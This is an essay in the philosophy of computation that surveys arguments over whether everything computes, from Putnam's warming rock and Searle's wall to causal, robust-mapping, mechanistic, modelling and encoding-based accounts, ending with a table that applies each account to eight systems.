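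Even philosophers who base representation on information do not accept that carrying information is enough for representing. Dretske added a learning period and Fodor added asymmetric dependence, partly to explain how a state can be wrong, and it is hard to see how a mug's temperature could be wrong about the coffee. The step from transforming representations to computing is also weak. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, few people would count painting a picture or recording a speech as computation. The argument therefore doesn't prove that everything computes, but anyone who explains computation in terms of information still has to explain what distinguishes a brain from a mug.

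### Planets, stomachs and washing machines

Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, explains why this challenge is hard to meet. Requiring a computer's states to have content that doesn't depend on an observer would count washing machines as computers but exclude the chess program Deep Junior. Planetary systems may carry information about the Big Bang, stomachs about what their owners ate recently, and washing machines about what their owners wore, whether or not anyone interprets them. Deep Junior's states represent positions on a board only because people interpret them that way.

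Shagrir thinks that conditions that do not mention information also fail to distinguish computing systems from other physical systems. Computation is mechanical, in that it runs the same way whatever its states mean, but a wash cycle is mechanical in this sense too. Fitting an abstract mathematical description is not distinctive either, since a planet's orbit also fits one. A third condition requires an algorithm, a procedure made up of discrete steps. In a loose sense every process has one, since we can describe any process as a series of steps. In a strict sense the requirement excludes analog computers and many neural networks.

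Shagrir concludes that these conditions, even together, fail to separate a single clear case of a computer from a clear case of something else. This may be too strong, because a strict requirement for an algorithm seems to separate a laptop from a stomach, even if it wrongly excludes the slide rule. Shagrir replies that the stomach also follows an algorithm at some level of description. That claim relies on arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, which do not depend on information.

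### Grush's charge against the neuroscientists

In 2001, Grush made a related objection to Churchland, Koch and Sejnowski's definition of computation, which matches a system's inputs and outputs to those of a function. *On Facing up to the Semantic Challenge*, a response to Grush, explains that the definition covers any process that follows a computable rule. Astronomers can compute the planets' future positions, but that doesn't mean the planets compute them. Grush wanted a principled way to distinguish systems that compute from systems whose behaviour someone can compute.

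One of Grush's examples is a computational account of a bullfrog nerve cell. Grush thought the account only used the standard method of simulating a system and testing the simulation by experiment, which is familiar from "computational physics, economics, meteorology, and dozens of other areas". If that were enough to show that the cell computes, a good weather model would show that the weather computes.

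Adding the natural requirement that the system's states carry information about its surroundings does not make this overly broad definition much narrower. The coffee mug meets the requirement. NeuWrite West explains that the pressure-sensitive cells in a mammal's feet do too. They fire more when the animal is heavier, so they carry information about how much it has eaten recently, even though they seem to have nothing to do with eating.

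Churchland and colleagues had already accepted that a sieve could count as a computer, so they could agree with much of this. Grush's objection is more serious for neuroscientists who want "the brain computes" to be a discovery about brains.

### The pail, the wall and the warming rock

Putnam and Searle use a different argument to reach a more extreme conclusion. Their argument concerns the decoding map, the rule that assigns physical states to the states of an abstract computation. If we can choose this map freely, it seems that we can find almost any computation in almost any object, even if the object's states don't correlate with anything outside it.

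According to Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition*, the idea goes back to the 1970s, when Ian Hinckfuss imagined a bucket of water sitting in the sun. Huge numbers of microscopic events take place in the water. William Lycan, who first discussed the example in print, asked whether by chance these events "might realize a human program for a brief period", given a suitable pairing of the events with the program's states.

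Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, makes the bolder claim that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word-processing program, because some pattern of moving molecules in the wall has the same structure as the program. He adds that a big enough wall runs every program, including any that the brain runs. His reason is that computers are defined by an assignment of 0s and 1s. Carburettors are defined by their physical effects, so nobody proposes to make them out of pigeons, but cognitive scientists do say that trained pigeons could carry out a computation. If pigeons qualify as a computer because someone can assign 0s and 1s to what they do, then everything else qualifies for the same reason.

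Putnam's 1988 book *Representation and Reality* gives a method for finding patterns like the one in Searle's wall, which Searle does not show how to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with a rock in the morning sun that warms through four temperatures, say 10, 11, 12 and 13 degrees. If we label 10 and 12 degrees as 0, and 11 and 13 degrees as 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, just like an abstract machine that switches between 0 and 1 at every step.

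Other labels give other machines. Only four machines have two states, no inputs and a fixed rule for what follows each state, and the rock can be made to match all four:

| Machine | 10° | 11° | 12° | 13° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches at every step | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Never changes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rock does the same thing in every row. To match a run of a thousand steps, we would divide the same rise in temperature into a thousand smaller intervals.

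This method can fail if the rock cools again, because the same temperature might then need two different labels. Putnam avoids the problem by using the rock's total physical state, down to the last detail, instead of its temperature. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument. Radiation from outside constantly affects any ordinary object, so Putnam holds that its total state never repeats exactly. Putnam considers the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 and a machine that has to go through the states ABABABA. The total states that the rock passes through in the first minute form a group s₁, those in the second minute form s₂, and so on up to s₇. Two broader physical states can then be defined:

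a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇

b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

The rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, as required. Putnam adds that these transitions are causal, because the rock's total state and the outside influences on it together determine what it does next. The same method works for any such object and any finite-state automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states) that takes no input.

Most critics reply by restricting which maps are allowed, for instance by requiring that the object would also have behaved correctly if circumstances had been different. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002), a rejoinder to Chalmers, relies on the weaker result that over a limited time every open system goes through the same sequence of states as one run of a program.

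Putnam accepts that a rock cannot run an automaton with inputs and outputs, because it has no suitable way to receive or produce them. But he claims that any object that gives the right output for each input runs every automaton with that pattern of inputs and outputs. Chalmers gives the example of two machines that output 0 whatever number they receive, one of which first works out whether the number is prime. If Putnam is right, the other machine is also testing for primes.

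### Reading one system as any program

The rock's labels fit a single sequence of events, whereas Wolpert and Korbel's argument covers every input on which a program finishes. Their argument applies to universal physical systems, which can run any program if someone sets them up with it. An ordinary laptop would be universal if its memory were unlimited.

Let p be a program, x an input and p(x) the resulting output. A universal system has a starting state for every pair (p, x) and a finishing state for every output. If it starts in the state for (p, x), the first finishing state it reaches is the one for p(x). To read the system as a doubling machine, we consider only the starting states that contain the doubling program and label each one with its input alone. The state for "double 3" is then labelled "3" and leads to "6". If we choose the squaring program instead, the state for "square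 3" is labelled "3" and leads to "9". We can do the same for any program, so one system with unchanging dynamics can be read as running any of infinitely many programs.

This doesn't mean that a single run is both doubling and squaring, because the two readings use different starting states. The proof compares only the start and the finish, though Wolpert and Korbel say it can be extended to the steps in between. It applies to a rock only if the rock is universal, which nobody has shown.

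The result is not very surprising for a laptop, since a laptop loaded with a doubling program is a doubling machine. It matters more for cells and brains, because no designer has specified a decoding map for them. Wolpert and Korbel add that even natural systems that are not universal generally fit many computations, so their dynamics alone do not determine which one they perform.

Shagrir shows that the same ambiguity can arise in a single electronic gate. The gate outputs more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5 volts, less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 volts otherwise. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 7 volts and the output is 4. If we count only voltages above 5 as a 1, the inputs are 0 and 1 and the output is 0, as in an AND gate, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If we count everything above 2.5 volts as a 1, the inputs are still 0 and 1 but the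 output is 1, as in an OR gate, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Both readings hold for every pair of inputs and, unlike Putnam's method, neither groups unrelated physical states together.

### What each argument threatens

If the argument from correlation worked, it would establish limited pancomputationalism, the view that every system performs one computation or a few. A washing machine's states may carry information about the clothes it recently washed, but they carry none about chess, and relabelling them would not change that. Putnam and Searle argue for unlimited pancomputationalism, the view that each system performs nearly every computation. An answer to one argument may not answer the other. For example, someone who denies that a mug represents anything still has to explain what is wrong with Putnam's labels. Someone who allows only one decoding map still has to address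 the washing machine's correlation with the clothes it washed.

Unlimited pancomputationalism would make claims about what the brain computes almost empty, because a rock would run any program that the brain runs. Searle wanted to know how the brain works, and complains that calling it a digital computer doesn't help if the liver, the solar system and the state of Kansas are digital computers in the same sense. Unlimited pancomputationalism would also be a problem for computer science, which compares machines by which functions they can compute and how efficiently. Under limited pancomputationalism, only the general claim that the brain computes is trivial. The more specific claim that the brain uses the two eyes' images to compute an object's distance could still be false, and would still tell us something about the brain.

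Searle thinks a tighter definition could probably exclude the wall, but that a deeper problem would remain, because nothing is a 0 or a 1 unless someone treats it as one. Chalmers replies that an observer can choose which computational description to use, but that whether a system satisfies the description is objective. Shagrir's gate partly supports each of them. Its voltages objectively fit the rules for both AND and OR, but nothing in the gate itself favours one reading over the other.

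Unlimited pancomputationalism is also a problem for theories on which running the right computation is enough for having a mind. If a rock runs every computation, it runs that one, so either the rock has a mind or the theory is false. Shagrir adds that each person's brain would run the computations for all possible minds. Putnam concluded that functionalism, which defines mental states by their causal roles, could not be a foundation for a theory of mind if it treated those roles as computational. The version of the argument with inputs and outputs also supports Putnam's conclusion, because two beings with the same outward behaviour would run the same computations, so their internal workings would make no difference to whether they had minds.

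Limited pancomputationalism is a smaller problem for these theories. Chalmers accepts that a rock implements a trivial machine with one state, but argues that very few physical systems have the causal structure needed to run a computation as complex as a mind's. Shagrir agrees, but points out that someone could build a large computer from gates that can each be read in two ways, so that it ran two equally complex computations at once. If the right computation is enough for a mind, the computer might have two minds. Chalmers accepts that one piece of matter could have more than one mind, but Shagrir thinks such cases make the theory less plausible.

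If a mug represents the room's temperature merely by correlating with it, representation of that kind cannot explain what is special about minds. The argument from correlation therefore raises a different problem for theories of mind, even though it doesn't imply that a mug runs a human program.

### The case for accepting that everything computes

Some philosophers, including Chalmers, reject unlimited pancomputationalism but accept the limited version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can say that the particular computation a system performs explains its behaviour, not the mere fact that it computes. Similarly, a physicist learns a good deal about a rock from how much mass it has, but nothing from the fact that it has mass, since all rocks do.

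In *A Dialogue Concerning Two World Systems* (Dodig-Crnkovic and Müller 2009), Dodig-Crnkovic goes further and argues that universality is a virtue in a theory of nature, because atomism also applies to all matter and scientists prefer general laws to narrow ones. Müller objects in *Pancomputationalism* (2014) that people who say everything computes cannot point to things that don't compute to explain what they mean, so they have to say what it would take for something not to compute. Atomists can say what it would take for their claim to be false, because matter might have been continuous. But if computing is just having some causal structure, only something without any causal structure would fail to compute, and "everything computes" would mean little more than "everything has causes".

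The defence also depends on what "everything computes" means. The 2009 dialogue distinguishes seven versions, from "the universe is a computer" to the claim that we can describe all processes as if they were computations. Müller thinks the weakest version is probably true but uninformative about the world. The strongest versions face the objection that if a hurricane were nothing but a computation, a perfect computer simulation of it would produce a hurricane. This objection doesn't apply to the claim that each system performs some computation, because a hurricane can compute and also be made of air and water.

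Shagrir also accepts that we can view everything as a computer, but asks why we view brains this way and not stomachs. On Shagrir's account, we view a system as a computer when we want to explain how it performs a task that we define by what its states represent, such as judging how far away an object is. We don't usually define the stomach's tasks this way, so we have no reason to view it as a computer. Whether something is a computer therefore depends partly on our perspective, but it doesn't follow that what the brain represents does too.

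The main difficulty for the defence is that even one system seems to perform too many computations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Piccinini's objection that models of the same galaxy or brain can divide it into cells of different sizes and use time steps of different lengths. Each model describes a different computation, and the system may fit all of them. Defenders can accept that it performs them all or look for a reason to single one out.

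In the tank with a pump, the pump responds to only two states of the needle, which is a reason to choose one description of the tank over others. Nothing responds to the rock's labelled temperatures, so there is no similar reason to choose any of the four machines in the table. A defender who chooses descriptions in this way may say that both the tank and the rock compute, but still needs to distinguish them to explain what the tank does.

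## Conditions that separate computing systems from other physical systems

Most replies to Putnam and Searle identify something that computers have and the warming rock lacks. Some philosophers restrict the decoding map, for instance by requiring the labels to fit what the system would have done in other circumstances. Others require something that no map can supply, such as a function, a subject matter or a user. Stricter conditions tend to exclude some systems that people would like to count as computing.

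### Transitions that would also hold from other starting states

The rock matched the machine that switches between 0 and 1 only because it happened to warm from 10 to 13 degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several stricter conditions. A counterfactual account requires that, for any transition from s₁ to s₂ in the computation, if the system were in any physical state that maps to s₁, it would go into one that maps to s₂. The rock does not meet this condition, because a rock at 10 degrees in the evening would cool. A causal account requires the first physical state to cause the second. The rock fails this condition too, because the sun, not the rock's being at 10 degrees, causes it to warm to 11.

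The motive for this condition is that a program covers inputs it never receives. People trust a calculator that has only ever added 2 and 3 because it would have given 9 for 4 and 5. The philosopher Jack Copeland adds that Putnam picks the computation first and then divides the physical process to fit it. Suppose someone fixed the labels for the rock's temperatures on Monday. If the rock went through 10, 10, 11 and 11 degrees on Tuesday, those labels would give 0, 0, 1, 1, a sequence the switching machine never produces.

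Critics reply that transitions the system never makes cannot affect what it is doing now. Bishop uses this point against the view that running the right program is enough for conscious experience. Deleting a branch of the program that a run never reaches would change nothing in that run, so it is hard to see how the deletion could end an experience. The point has less force against the claim that a system computes. A fuse that has never blown still protects a circuit because of what it would do if the current rose, and whether a system computes could likewise depend on what it would do in other conditions.

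Chalmers found a more technical difficulty, which is that counterfactuals don't rule out enough by themselves. Suppose a rock contains a clock that keeps ticking whatever happens around it, and a dial that someone can set to A or B. If we label even ticks 0 and odd ticks 1 when the dial is at A, and the reverse when it is at B, the rock switches between 0 and 1 from either starting state, whatever its surroundings. With more dial settings, the same method works for any larger machine without inputs.

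Chalmers's solution is to consider the parts of each state. In a real computer, these include the separate bits of memory, and the next value of each part depends on the present values of others. Chalmers requires a separate physical component for each part, with the same pattern of dependence among the components. The clock and dial lack this structure. To implement a machine with 100 bits of memory, an object needs 100 components that affect one another in the right way, and very few objects have them.

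Requiring a computation to match a system's causal structure is a good answer to Putnam because it limits which computations a system performs. But everything has some causal structure, so everything still performs some computation, as Chalmers accepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anderson and Piccinini object that computation cannot simply be a system's causal structure. Even in a computer circuit, the computational description leaves out most of what the microscopic parts do to one another. A defender could reply that the description only has to match the causal structure at some level of detail, but would then need a reason to choose that level.

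### Physical states that reveal as much as the computation does

In *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, Anderson and Piccinini summarise a condition meant to separate computing systems from other physical systems, which they call physical-computational equivalence. As a system changes, its physical states must carry the same information about the course of the computation as the computational states they map to, "neither more nor less". This is the central requirement of their robust mapping account, which they set out in a 2024 book.

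The warming rock's temperature carries too much information about how far the run has gone. If an observer looks at the rock at one of the four steps, chosen at random, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about which step it is. Learning that the computational state is 0 removes 1 bit, because the run could still be at the first or third step. Learning that the temperature is 10 degrees removes both bits, because the rock is at 10 degrees only once. The mismatch grows with the length of the run. Over 1,000 steps, the computational state would still give 1 bit, while the temperature would give almost 10.

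In an electronic circuit that switches between 0 and 1, the voltage for a 0 might be 0.1 volts on one occasion and 0.2 on another. If the variation is random, knowing the exact voltage reveals no more about how many times the circuit has switched than knowing that it is at 0. All the physical states that count as 0 are therefore interchangeable for the computation. The states within each of Putnam's groups are not interchangeable, because he builds the groups from whatever states the rock was in at the required moments.

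*Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation* (Kersten, 2026) explains how Anderson and Piccinini grade descriptions of physical systems as implementing computations. A description is weak if it only maps physical states and lawful transitions to computational ones. It is robust if it also meets the equivalence condition, and strong if it is robust and an agent could use the system for a computational purpose. Ordinary digital computers have strong descriptions, while Putnam-style mappings are weak at best. Anderson and Piccinini count a system as computing only if it has at least a robust description.

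The condition applies only to the parts or variables that the mapping concerns, such as the voltages in a computer chip. A chip can therefore meet it even though the chip warms up as it works and its temperature reveals how long it has been running. But some natural systems seem to meet the condition too. The Earth's orientation at noon and midnight in one place alternates between two states, and would do so from either, and its orientation at noon does not reveal which noon it is. The rotating Earth thus seems to meet the condition for the same two-state machine that the rock failed to match. If so, the condition excludes the rock only because it warms in one direction.

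Anderson and Piccinini say that their account rules out both limited and unlimited pancomputationalism. This claim could be true even if the Earth computes, because it requires only that some systems do not compute. They could accept that a planet is a very simple clock, but anyone who finds it absurd that a planet computes will need a further condition to exclude planets.

In a commentary for The Brains Blog, the philosopher Danielle Williams says that the robust mapping account handles artifacts well, but objects that the book turns to Piccinini's earlier mechanistic account to explain computation in living things. A single theory of computation would then need two approaches. Anderson and Piccinini may not see this as a problem, because they regard robust mapping as an ingredient that can improve other accounts.

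### A function that the system can fail to perform

On the mechanistic account, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have functions, and the function of the whole is to process its states by a rule that does not depend on what the system is made of. Hurricanes and planets do not compute because they have no such functions. A stomach has a function, but it does not compute because digestion depends on particular chemicals.

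A system that has a function can also miscompute. If a fault in an adding circuit fixes the last binary digit of its output at 0, the circuit will respond to 2 and 3 with 100 (4) instead of 101 (5). On a causal account, the circuit is now correctly computing a different mathematical function, one that adds two numbers and then sets the last digit of the sum to 0, whereas on the mechanistic account it has failed to add. Engineers describe faulty circuits in the second way, and it would be hard to repair computers without doing so.

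Miscomputing is different from misrepresenting. If the float on the tank gauge sticks, the needle misrepresents the level, but the pump may still respond correctly to the needle. If the needle correctly drops to Low but a faulty switch leaves the pump off, the system miscomputes. Comparing the needle with the water would reveal the first fault but not the second.

The account has the same difficulties as theories of function. If functions depend on history, a laptop assembled by a chance lightning strike would not compute, at least at first, even if it ran every program perfectly. Functions can also be indeterminate, as in the dispute over whether a frog's internal state represents flies or dark specks.

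In *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, Coelho Mollo recommends using functions to explain computation, and then computation to help explain representation, which reverses the usual order. The circuit a frog uses to catch flies shows why this might work. It may follow the same rule, such as "snap if the signal exceeds a threshold", whether its function is to detect flies or dark specks. This indeterminacy in its function affects what the signal represents, but need not affect what the circuit computes.

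Another objection concerns the requirement that computation be independent of its material. In *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out*, a commentary on Anderson and Piccinini, Miłkowski, who also favours a mechanistic account, argues that medium-independent properties exist at every scale, and doubts that they have a special role in computation. Almost any process can be described without mentioning its material. For example, we can describe digestion as a tank that empties at a certain rate. A mechanist can answer that the requirement applies to a system's function, not to every available description of it, and that a stomach must do more than empty at the right rate to perform its function.

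### Relations that match relations in the world

Shagrir agrees that computation is independent of the material but doubts that function is what the definition still lacks. On Shagrir's modelling account, a system computes when its own mathematical relations match relations among the things it represents. Let g be the physical process that takes the system's input to its output. The system computes if it meets three conditions:

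- **Mirroring.** The process g preserves a relation R in some target domain. Each physical value corresponds to something in the target, and g takes x to y exactly when the thing corresponding to x stands in R to the thing corresponding to y.
- **Implementing.** The process implements a formal structure whose input-output function f is the mathematical form that g and R share.
- **Representing.** The inputs and outputs represent the corresponding things in the target.

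Shagrir's main example is the oculomotor integrator, a network in the brainstem that helps control the eyes. When the head turns, the eyes turn the other way at the same speed, which keeps the image steady. The balance organs of the inner ear signal how fast the head is turning, but the eye muscles also need a signal for where the eyes should be. In 1968, David Robinson reported that some cells along this pathway fire in proportion to the speed of the head, while others, which drive an eye muscle, fire in proportion to the position of the eye. Robinson inferred that something between them integrates the speed signal over time.

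An eye that turns at 30 degrees a second for 0.2 seconds, and then at 10 degrees a second for 0.1 seconds, has moved 6 + 1 = 7 degrees. Integration relates the eye's velocity to its position. It also relates the integrator's input signals, which stand for velocity, to its output signals, which stand for position. Here f is integration, R is the relation between the eye's velocity and position, and g is what the neurons do. The integrator implements a mathematical function, but it represents the eye's velocity and position, not numbers.

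The network also stores its result. People can hold their eyes still in complete darkness for dozens of seconds, during which the network maintains a steady pattern of activity, with a different pattern for each eye position. In the standard model, these patterns lie along a line, so that the distance between two patterns mirrors the distance between two eye positions. The storage is imperfect, and healthy people's eyes usually drift in the dark by less than a degree a second. For Shagrir, a match in inputs and outputs is enough, without this richer match inside the system.

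The match explains why integration is the right operation for the task, which a bare correlation between neurons and eyes would not explain. Requiring this match also excludes some systems that handle representations without computing. An old film projector would work in the same way if its frames were in a different order, so what happens inside it does not mirror how the events in the film are related. Stomachs, rocks and planets fail the third condition because their states don't represent anything. Shagrir accepts that they could compute if someone gave their states suitable contents.

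Shagrir's argument that representation is necessary starts from the electronic gate that we can read as either AND or OR. Suppose the gate sorts fruit. A medium or high output stands for an orange and a low output for an apple, but only a high output makes a mechanical arm move. The OR reading explains how the gate sorts oranges from apples, while the AND reading explains when the arm moves. Shagrir argues that in such a case scientists who want to explain the sorting will choose OR, and that content therefore determines what the gate computes.

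A mechanist could object that if a medium output never makes anything happen, it is unclear why it stands for an orange, unless a designer or another part of the machine treats it that way. If something does, the mechanist could say that this use, not the content, favours OR. Shagrir answers that if function and content always agree, function merely explains where the content comes from, and computation still depends on content. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether function or content is more basic.

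The account's main problem is that a machine that alphabetizes meaningless words does not clearly count as a computing system. One could say that the machine represents letters and their order, but that sets a very low standard for representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects more generally that the mathematical theory of computation does not seem to presuppose representation. Shagrir concedes that the account does not cover every use of the word "computation", but defends it as a better way to separate computing systems from others, particularly in neuroscience.

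### Encoding, decoding and prediction

Horsman and colleagues define physical computing as using a physical system to predict the outcome of an abstract process. In their abstraction/representation theory, someone who wants to know 01 + 10 encodes the two binary numbers as voltages, lets the circuit run, and decodes the final voltages as 11. The circuit must give the same answer, within an acceptable error, as working out the sum would have given. If m′ is the result of the abstract process and m is the decoded result of the physical one, then

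|m′ − m| < ε

where the purpose determines how small ε must be. A slide rule that gives 6.006 for 2 times 3 is accurate enough for many engineers. There must also be at least one basic physical operation that takes inputs to outputs, and a tested theory of the device that gives its users confidence in answers they have not checked.

This excludes the labels on the rock because nobody could have used them to find anything out. Whoever chooses the labels must first see the final temperature and already know the answer. A soap film between pegs sometimes settles into a network that is not the shortest one connecting them, although it is often said to compute the shortest. Horsman and colleagues regard such cases as experiments or engineering in progress, rather than computation, until there is a reliable theory of when the device gives the right answer.

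Horsman and colleagues hold that computation requires a user, who need not be human or conscious. They argue that this does not make computation subjective, because observers can investigate whether, for example, a student is encoding a problem into a calculator. On their account, if the user disappears before the answer is decoded, no computation takes place, even though the circuit goes through the same steps. They compare this to Egyptian hieroglyphs in the centuries when nobody could read them, which they say were only potentially communication. Many people would say instead that the calculator computed an answer that nobody read.

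The theory has since expanded to count more systems as computers. *When does a control system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2026) concludes that all control systems compute. In one kind of thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools until it touches a contact and switches on the heater. The paper counts the strip, the contact and the temperature setting as the computer, and the heater as its user, or more exactly as a stand-in for the engineer who designed the system. A steam engine's governor computes for the same reason. When a driver keeps adjusting a car's heating knob, the driver is the computer and the heater is again the user.

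The philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that a system can behave intelligently without computing. He accepted that the angle of the governor's arms is closely related to the engine's speed, but insisted that "mere correlation does not make something a representation". He proposed asking whether describing the governor as representing something helps to explain it. Horsman and colleagues answer that it does, because the description explains why the engineer designed the linkages as they are and puts mechanical, digital and human controllers in a single class.

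This reply shows that the description is useful to engineers, but it may not show that the engine uses the governor as a student uses a calculator. Steam flows through a valve, but the engine does not pose a problem or read an answer. If a stand-in for an engineer is enough for computation, then the tank with a pump computes too, and so does the float valve that refills a toilet cistern. The extended theory then resembles the mechanistic account, since the engineer's purpose plays much the same role as a function. Dehghani makes a related criticism of the original theory, that it places no restriction on what counts as a representation and so allows the arbitrary labels it was meant to exclude.

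### An internal state that selects the next operation

To exclude arbitrary labels, Dehghani requires groups of physical states to follow an abstract rule despite noise. The groups must lie more than 2ε apart, where ε is now the uncertainty in the physical state. Each group must lead to the correct next group with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small allowance for error. Dehghani says a rock in flight does not compute its trajectory, because its motion is not organised in this way. Billiard balls can compute if someone arranges their collisions to carry out logical operations.

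The closure criterion is an additional condition for *autonomous* computation. Let y be some internal state that the system reads, and let C be the rule that selects an operation for each value of y. The system's next state is then

xₙ₊₁ = F_C(yₙ)(xₙ)

where F_C(yₙ) is the physical operation that the rule selects at step n. For comparison, if a person chooses the operations, the same system may still compute, but not autonomously. A desktop computer meets the criterion because its own memory and circuits determine which instruction comes next.

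The criterion is mainly a test for physical reservoirs, which usually fail it because, as with the tray of ripples, nothing in the medium depends on the readout's answer. Dehghani proposes an experiment to add this feedback to the bouncing droplet. A detector would measure the energy of the waves and change the timing of the bounces whenever the energy rose above a threshold, so the droplet would begin to erase its own record. A second, lower threshold would turn the erasing off, which prevents the detector from switching rapidly between the two settings.

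Closure does not measure how much a system can compute. A controller that only switches back and forth between two operations meets the closure criterion, while a powerful reservoir with an external readout can fail it. The criterion is therefore unsuitable as a general test for computation, and Dehghani does not use it as one. It also provides no procedure for finding the right groups of states, which could be very hard to identify in a brain.

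### Verdicts on eight systems

The table applies these conditions to eight systems. Some verdicts are inferences, because the original proposals do not cover every case. "Correlation alone" means that a system computes if its states carry information and change. "Yes" under the causal account means the system performs some computation, however simple.

| System | Correlation alone | Causal or counterfactual | Robust mapping | Mechanistic | Modelling | Encoding and decoding | Autonomous (closure) |
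|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun-warmed rock | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Tree rings | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No | No | No | No |
| Stomach | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Planets | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | No | No | No | No |
| Bucket with trained readout | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | If well tested | No |
| Slide rule | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | While in use | No |
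| Desktop computer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If its states represent | While in use | Yes |
| Brain | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

The first two columns are identical, but for different reasons. A causal account assigns the rock only very simple computations and denies that it switches between 0 and 1 in the way Putnam's labels suggest. Correlation alone doesn't settle which computation a system performs. So the causal account avoids the conclusion that a rock runs every program, but it is still compatible with limited pancomputationalism.

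Tree rings are a clearer case of carrying information than the rock, because scientists learn about past rainfall from them. Scientists decode the rings, but nobody sets up the rain to encode a problem in them, so a scientist who studies the rings is measuring something rather than running a computer. Trees also didn't evolve rings to keep records. An account of computation loses very little by excluding tree rings, because calling them computers would not help explain how they form or what they show.

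The stomach is harder to exclude than it first appears because it regulates its own acidity, and on the 2026 version of abstraction/representation theory all control systems compute. No engineer designed the stomach, however, so whether it computes depends on what could serve as its user. A mechanist can say that the stomach's job is chemical, but the part that regulates acidity might have a simpler job that a different mechanism could do just as well. The answer may therefore differ between the organ and one of its control circuits, so anyone making a claim about "the stomach" needs to specify which they mean.

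The bucket's "Yes" verdicts apply to the whole apparatus, which engineers trained to give certain answers. Without the readout, the bucket is no better a candidate for a computing system than the rock. The closure criterion is stricter because it depends on how the water and the readout affect each other. That is useful for an engineer who wants a machine to run unattended, but it would be odd to say that a bucket that correctly recognises spoken words computes nothing.

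A slide rule also fails the closure criterion, since a person chooses every operation, but this only means that it is not autonomous. If closure were necessary for all computation, most of the calculating tools people used before electronic computers would not count as computing. Under Horsman and colleagues' original theory, a slide rule in a drawer does not compute, which few people would dispute.

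The desktop computer is the least controversial system in the table, but two of the accounts raise doubts about it. The modelling account may exclude a computer that sorts meaningless strings, and abstraction/representation theory excludes one whose results nobody ever reads. Computer scientists would be unlikely to accept either exclusion. The mechanistic account avoids both problems, but it makes computation depend on what a machine is for. Two physically identical machines could then differ in whether they compute, if only one had a designer or a suitable history.

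The accounts mostly agree on whether the brain computes, but they require different evidence. Anderson and Piccinini argue that cognition involves computation in their sense, and say that finding its physical signature requires empirical study of neural systems. On the modelling account, Shagrir can cite the oculomotor integrator, for which there is good evidence of both the operation and the match with the eye. That evidence supports a claim about one network, not the whole brain. To meet the closure criterion, a neuroscientist would have to identify stable groups of neural states and show that they select what later circuits do. Horsman and colleagues try to show that a steam governor computes. If they succeed, that would remove one argument against computation in the brain, but it would not provide any of this evidence.

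In another commentary for The Brains Blog, the philosopher André Curtis-Trudel doubts that these accounts need to compete, and compares computing to counting. A pile of cards is one pack or 52 cards, depending on what we are counting, and nobody needs a general theory of which count is legitimate. *Computation in Context* (2024) develops a similar view, on which a system computes only relative to a way of labelling its states. This does not imply that computation is trivial, because there can be good reasons to prefer one labelling to another.

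This fits many of the disagreements in the table. An engineer choosing a material for a reservoir and a neuroscientist explaining eye movements have different reasons to call something a computer. But once someone has asked how many cards there are, the answer is 52, regardless of what they want it to be. It should also be possible to prove wrong a claim that a brain or a bucket computes, which requires its author to fix the labels and the condition before looking at the result.
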